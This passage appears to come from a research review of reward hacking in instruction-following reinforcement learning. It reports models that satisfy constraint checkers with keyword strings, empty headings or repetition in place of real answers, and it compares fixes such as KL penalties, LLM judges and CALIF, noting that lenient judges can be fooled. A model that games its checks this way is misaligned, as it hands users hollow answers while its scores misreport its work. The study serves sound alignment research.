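The reward had levelled off at its maximum by step 180, but responses kept getting shorter. Some responses at step 180 contained only the words or symbols that the constraint required. By step 390, some also had empty section headings or repeated a single phrase at length. A short response can be good, so length alone doesn't prove hacking, but these examples make it hard to attribute the collapse in length to more concise writing.

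Yoon and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate response quality from 1 to 10. Quality on IFBench fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96, while average constraint satisfaction rose by 18 points. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

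Quality fell most in the "words" category, which was also the category whose constraints the starting policies met least often. This fits how GRPO computes advantages, since a very short answer that passes the check gets a larger advantage when full answers usually fail.

### Could the constraints themselves be to blame?

Some constraints make a good answer harder to write, so a drop in quality doesn't necessarily mean the model is hacking the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary would probably be worse than one written without the constraint.

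The rating method adds to the problem. In both their study and the one by Yoon and colleagues, the judge rates a response against the request alone, for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A judge that isn't given the alphabet rule will treat a summary that follows it as just strangely worded, and will give a good rating to a normal summary that ignores it. This rating is the wrong measure for the few IFBench constraints that forbid answering the request.

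Yoon and colleagues' results can be used to test this objection because they group prompts by whether the responses passed the verifier before and after training. On prompts that the starting policy failed and the trained model passed, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Obeying the constraint could explain some of that loss. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model passed both times. Both responses to each of these prompts met the same constraint, and the judge was unaware of it both times, so the objection doesn't explain this second loss.

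The difference between 2.05 and 1.26 isn't a reliable estimate of the unavoidable loss from obeying a constraint. The prompts that the model passed before training probably had easier constraints, which may cause a smaller loss. With a modified reward, the same team's models lost only 0.28 points on prompts that they newly passed, which is some evidence that the loss is generally small. However, those models learned to meet fewer constraints and may have skipped the hardest ones.

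The constraints are also unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval 2 result, since that benchmark doesn't add any to its requests. Rating answers without regard to the constraints can't explain the losses on ComplexBench, whose scoring takes them into account. Hard constraints and the rating method probably account for part of the measured decline, but training also taught these models to give worse answers than meeting the constraints required.

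### Signs of the problem in released models

Yoon and colleagues also tested leading models on IFBench, measuring answer quality by the average rating from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. All the models they tested without constraints got high ratings, so the lower quality wasn't due to a lack of capability. Adding the constraints lowered quality, and it fell most in the models that met the most constraints.

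In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its explanation when it saw only the request. When it was also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The constraint left plenty of room for an explanation, so this is a clear failure to answer. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from it how often the model does this.

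The pattern across models isn't enough to establish that constraint training lowered quality, because the models also differ in size, data and many other parts of their training. More importantly, the same pattern could appear even if no model hacked the constraints. A model that ignores a hard constraint can write its usual good answer and get a high rating despite failing the verifier, while one that follows the constraint as well as possible may get a lower rating. Comparing only responses that pass would reduce this problem, but the comparison would still include harder prompts for models that pass more often.

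Earlier results suggest that verifier rewards don't always produce this trade-off. Pyatkin and colleagues compared verifier results with judge ratings for four existing models. The relationship between the two was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and most positive for Tülu 3 70B, even though Tülu's training used constraint verifiers.

OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs. In all three, the later version met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers, and its responses were less likely given the request alone. The two versions in each pair share the same earlier training, which rules out many of the differences between unrelated models. But the reinforcement learning stage also covered tasks other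 than following constraints, so the decline can't be attributed to the constraint rewards alone.

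## Which changes to the reward or the data reduce the problem?

The most useful changes for reducing constraint hacking add a signal of whether the response answers the request. They usually reduce the gain in constraint satisfaction, and most of them require a second model during training. More varied training constraints help the model follow new types of constraints, but they don't address hacking, because the verifiers still don't check whether the response answers the request.

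### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest fix is to raise β, which keeps the model closer to its starting policy, but this can also keep it from learning to satisfy the constraints. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05 and tested each model on IFBench. At their default of 0.001, constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22% to 41.44% and response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. At 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00%.

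The penalty discourages both good and bad drift from the starting policy. If that policy usually breaks a constraint, a good answer that satisfies the constraint is unlikely under it, so the penalty discourages that answer along with the hacks.

Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent hacking. Their runs without a check on the user's intent had high hack rates with or without the penalty. However, the only coefficient they report is 0.005, a tenth of the value that restored quality for Qwen3-1.7B, so a stronger penalty might have worked for them, though with a similar downside.

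### A reward model for overall quality

Pyatkin and colleagues brought back the reward model that verifiers had replaced, but only for responses that earn something from the verifier. If V is the verifier reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

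They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. If a pass is worth 1, a good answer that passes gets a reward of 2, a hacked response gets 0.5, and a good answer that fails the check gets 0. Hacking therefore still gets a higher reward than answering well but missing the constraint.

Whether this matters depends on the other responses in the group. For the relativity request with fixed keyword counts, GRPO might sample one full answer that fails the constraint, one that passes, and two keyword strings. With the verifier alone, the keyword strings get an advantage of +0.58. With the new reward, they get −0.33 and the full answer that passes gets +1.67, so training moves away from the hack. But if both full answers fail, the new rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the keyword strings get an advantage of +1. The fix therefore works only if the model already sometimes answers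 well and meets the constraint in the same response.

When training started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, this reward produced an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 31.6%, compared with 21.3% after plain IF-RLVR and 33.5% before training. But the IFBench score was only 30%, compared with 44.6% after plain IF-RLVR and 25.5% before training. Relative to plain IF-RLVR, this reward avoided most of the drop in chat quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on new constraint types. The comparison isn't clean because this run used 8 samples per prompt instead of the usual 16.

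The Tülu 3 paper advised against adding reward-model scores to verifier rewards, based on runs with GSM8K mathematics problems. That advice probably doesn't apply to constraints, because their verifiers, unlike those for mathematics, don't check the answer.

### A language model that checks the answer

Guo and colleagues removed the reward for hacks. Their IntentCheck is an LLM judge that reads the request without its strict constraints and decides whether the response fulfils it. The reward is 1 if the response passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise. In the relativity example, the full answer that passes gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three responses get −0.58 each. If no response both answers the request and meets the constraint, all four get 0 and the group provides no reward signal, which is better than rewarding keyword strings.

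An all-or-nothing reward wastes a lot of training if the prompts are too hard. The team therefore had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each prompt eight times and kept only those it passed one to four times. Training without this filter lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points.

With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, and its average over 12 general benchmarks barely changed (66.95 to 67.18). The run without IntentCheck scored about six points higher on IFEval, but some of those points may have come from hacks.

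The paper's introduction credits IntentCheck with cutting the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60% but doesn't identify the two models compared. The 14.53% figure is not the peak hack rate of the run with programs alone, which was 65.7%. The ablations show the direction of the effect more clearly. Hack rates were high without IntentCheck and much lower with it, even when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, though the general benchmark average fell by 2.25 points with that judge.

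Peng and colleagues divided the verification differently in VerIF. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else, such as style and content. Each part gives a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the average. This reward doesn't directly measure whether the response answers the request, but a bare string of keywords would fail most requirements about content.

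The team collected such requirements in bulk by having a language model list the constraints that each existing response already satisfied. This produced about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints, 77.7% of which need a judge. They then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with different parts of the reward removed. CFBench, in the table below, is a Chinese benchmark that scores responses against checklists.

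| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge only, code-checkable constraints ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training with code checks alone made the model worse on CFBench than before training. Adding the judge improved all three scores, including IFEval, where code can check every constraint. This is the main exception to the usual trade-off between constraints and quality, but it's a weak one, because code alone left more than three quarters of the constraints in this data unchecked. That made it a much poorer training signal here than in ordinary IF-RLVR.

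The full reward also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.9% to 22.0%. The starting model had not yet had preference training, so it had a lot of room to improve. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

Judge models need a lot of compute. IntentCheck's judge took eight GPUs in addition to the eight that trained the 7-billion-parameter model. Running QwQ-32B as a judge also took eight, and waiting for rewards took up about 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues used QwQ's judgments to train a 7-billion-parameter replacement that runs on a single GPU. It was somewhat less effective, with an IFEval score of 80.0%.

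### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues avoided the judge by using a model that is already in memory for the KL penalty, the starting policy. It estimates log p(y|x), the term from Bayes' rule that the verifier reward leaves out, by reading the response y after the request x alone and averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens:

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

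For the relativity request, which asks for an emoji after every sentence, the starting policy's answer scores −1.25. After plain IF-RLVR, the model wrote one sentence about relativistic speed and another saying that every sentence ends with an emoji, and that response scores −5.05.

Rewarding a high ℓ creates a new hack. Yoon and colleagues gave passing responses a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ). For Qwen3-1.7B, the average ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after plain IF-RLVR. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences dropping from 0.713 to 0.177. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, another copy of it is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average likelihood.

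Their solution, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraint and one without. The likelihood of each, given the request alone, sets a bound: ℓ₀ for the response written with the constraint and ℓ₁ for the one written without it. If v is the verifier reward, the new reward is

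$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

A passing response gets the bonus if it fits the request at least as well as the starting policy's constrained answer did. If it is even more predictable than an ordinary unconstrained answer, it gets nothing, because such a high likelihood suggests repetition. (When ℓ₀ happens to exceed ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.)

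A bonus of 0.1 is too small to compete with a verifier reward of 1 when some responses in a group pass and others fail. In the relativity example, the two keyword strings still get an advantage of +0.50, compared with +0.72 for the full answer that passes. But if all the responses pass and half of them get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when all the responses get the same verifier reward, the bonus alone determines the advantages, whatever its size. This probably explains why CALIF preserved quality with every bonus the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

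Both bounds turned out to be necessary for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Plain IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, hacked responses also get the bonus, and the result is much the same as with plain IF-RLVR. Without the upper bound, responses get longer and quality falls by about half a point. Estimating each bound from eight responses, instead of the usual single random response, made little difference.

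Averaged over the five model configurations, CALIF kept quality at 4.59, slightly above its level before training. It also beat the starting policy in 40 of the 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, compared with 14 for plain IF-RLVR. But constraint satisfaction rose only from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half of the gain from plain IF-RLVR. Some of plain IF-RLVR's extra gain presumably had no value, because it came from responses like "config".

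The lower bound ℓ₀ may also limit real improvement. It is set by a response from the starting policy, which often ignores the constraint and writes a normal answer. A good answer that follows an odd constraint looks less natural than that response, so it can fall below ℓ₀ and miss the bonus.

The same team compared CALIF with rewards from an LLM judge, which gave the 0.1 bonus to passing responses that it rated above its own average. They tried two judges, the starting policy and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. CALIF beat both on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. The larger judge led to higher response quality than CALIF in both cases (5.43 to 5.23 for Tülu 3), but it had an advantage on this measure because its training prompt was also the evaluation prompt. These results don't show that CALIF is better than IntentCheck, because a hacked response still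 earned the full verifier reward with these judges, whereas it would have earned nothing under IntentCheck.

### Content requirements in the training data

Another approach is to change the prompts so that answering the request becomes one of the constraints. Goldstein and colleagues did this in LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 document-writing tasks. Each task gives a topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to particular sections. For example, the history section of a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times, and trace the event's origins. Code checks the first two requirements, and an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, checks the third. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and the other constraints for 90%.

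Under the paper's formula, a response that met only the checkable constraints could earn about half the reward, although the paper says that a response without meaningful content would earn almost nothing. The 90% share of the reward covers both checkable constraints and content, and the sampling procedure draws on both in similar numbers. Full answers still earn considerably more, which may be enough to discourage hacking.

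Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of collapse when trained on this data. Its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no sampled response was both high-scoring and shorter than 30 words, whereas many were after training on IFTrain.

Documents with outlines are naturally long, so the team also trained on a version without outlines, in which constraints apply to the whole response, as in IFTrain. They report healthy training there too, but give no figures. The outlines are therefore unlikely to explain the healthy training, but LIFT-Train still differs from IFTrain in its topics and the difficulty of its constraints. Its checkable constraints cover things like language, letter case and emoji counts, which a full answer can meet easily. GRPO favours hacks when full answers tend to fail, so these constraints might cause little hacking even without the content requirements. Training on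 LIFT-Train with only its checkable constraints would show whether this is true, but no published run has done so.

LIFT-Train also barely raised scores on other benchmarks. The IFBench score rose by 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for IFTrain, and the AdvancedIF and ComplexBench scores each rose by less than a point. The only large gain, from 42.3% to 82.2%, was on the team's own benchmark, which uses the same kinds of tasks and the same judge as the training.

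AdvancedIF trains models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A fine-tuned judge checks each response against the list. Goldstein and colleagues report that the resulting skill transfers to instruction-following benchmarks outside the training data. Outside researchers would find this hard to reproduce because the training data, rubric generator, judge and training code are not public.

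### Can the judges be trusted?

Most of these fixes replace an easily satisfied program with a language model judge, which may itself be easy to fool. Goldstein and colleagues compared Gemma-4-31B with human annotators on 305 responses, each paired with one requirement. The judge scored 0.73 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to valid and invalid responses and has a maximum of 1. It accepted 45 of the 78 invalid responses but wrongly rejected only 6 of the 227 valid ones. When it had to find the relevant passage in a whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78 invalid responses.

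If a judge is too lenient, reinforcement learning can teach the model to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Peng and colleagues may have seen this. Reward rose fastest when the judge checked every constraint, but the resulting model did worse on all three benchmarks than the one trained with both code and a judge. They suggest that a judge may be easier to hack than code.

LLM judges are also bad at counting. In a preliminary test, Peng and colleagues had QwQ-32B choose which of two responses better followed the instructions. It chose correctly for 31.5% of pairs where the worse response broke only constraints that code can check, and for 48.1% of pairs where the worse response broke only other constraints. Guessing would get 50%, so ties probably counted as errors. Using code for the checkable constraints raised the first figure to 61.3%. This is a good reason to keep the code verifiers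 and use the judge only for what they can't check.

A judge may still catch the worst hacks despite the 45 wrongly accepted responses, because noticing that "China" isn't a chapter of a novel is much easier than deciding whether a paragraph covers a topic in enough detail. This may be why even a small judge lowered the hack rate for Guo and colleagues. Judges seem reliable enough to stop one-word answers, but a long, fluent response that avoids the question could get through.

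### Comparing the fixes

The table below gives each score before training, after training without the fix, and after training with it. Without the fix, programmed checks alone set the reward, except in the IntentCheck row, where the reward still included criteria judged by a language model. Only the KL penalty and CALIF rows share a model, data and tests, so the other rows can't be used to rank the methods. The quality measures also differ, and two of them have no published figure for training without the fix.

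| Fix | Model | Constraint score | Quality measure | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench: 22.2 → 41.4 → 23.0 | Judge rating: 3.98 → 2.16 → 3.98 | None |
| CALIF | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench: 22.2 → 41.4 → 28.8 | Judge rating: 3.98 → 2.16 → 4.01 | Two responses per prompt before training; at most one extra pass through the starting policy per response |
| Reward model | Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFBench: 25.5 → 44.6 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 21.3 → 31.6 | An 8-billion-parameter reward model |
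| IntentCheck | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval: 72.6 → 90.0 → 83.7 | Average of 12 general benchmarks: 67.0 → not given → 67.2 | A 32-billion-parameter judge |
| VerIF | Tülu 3 8B SFT | IFEval: 68.4 → 74.7 → 84.5 | AlpacaEval 2: 7.9 → not given → 22.0 | A 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge |
| LIFT-Train | Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench: 27.0 → 43.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 37.4 → 40.1 | A 31-billion-parameter judge and new training data |
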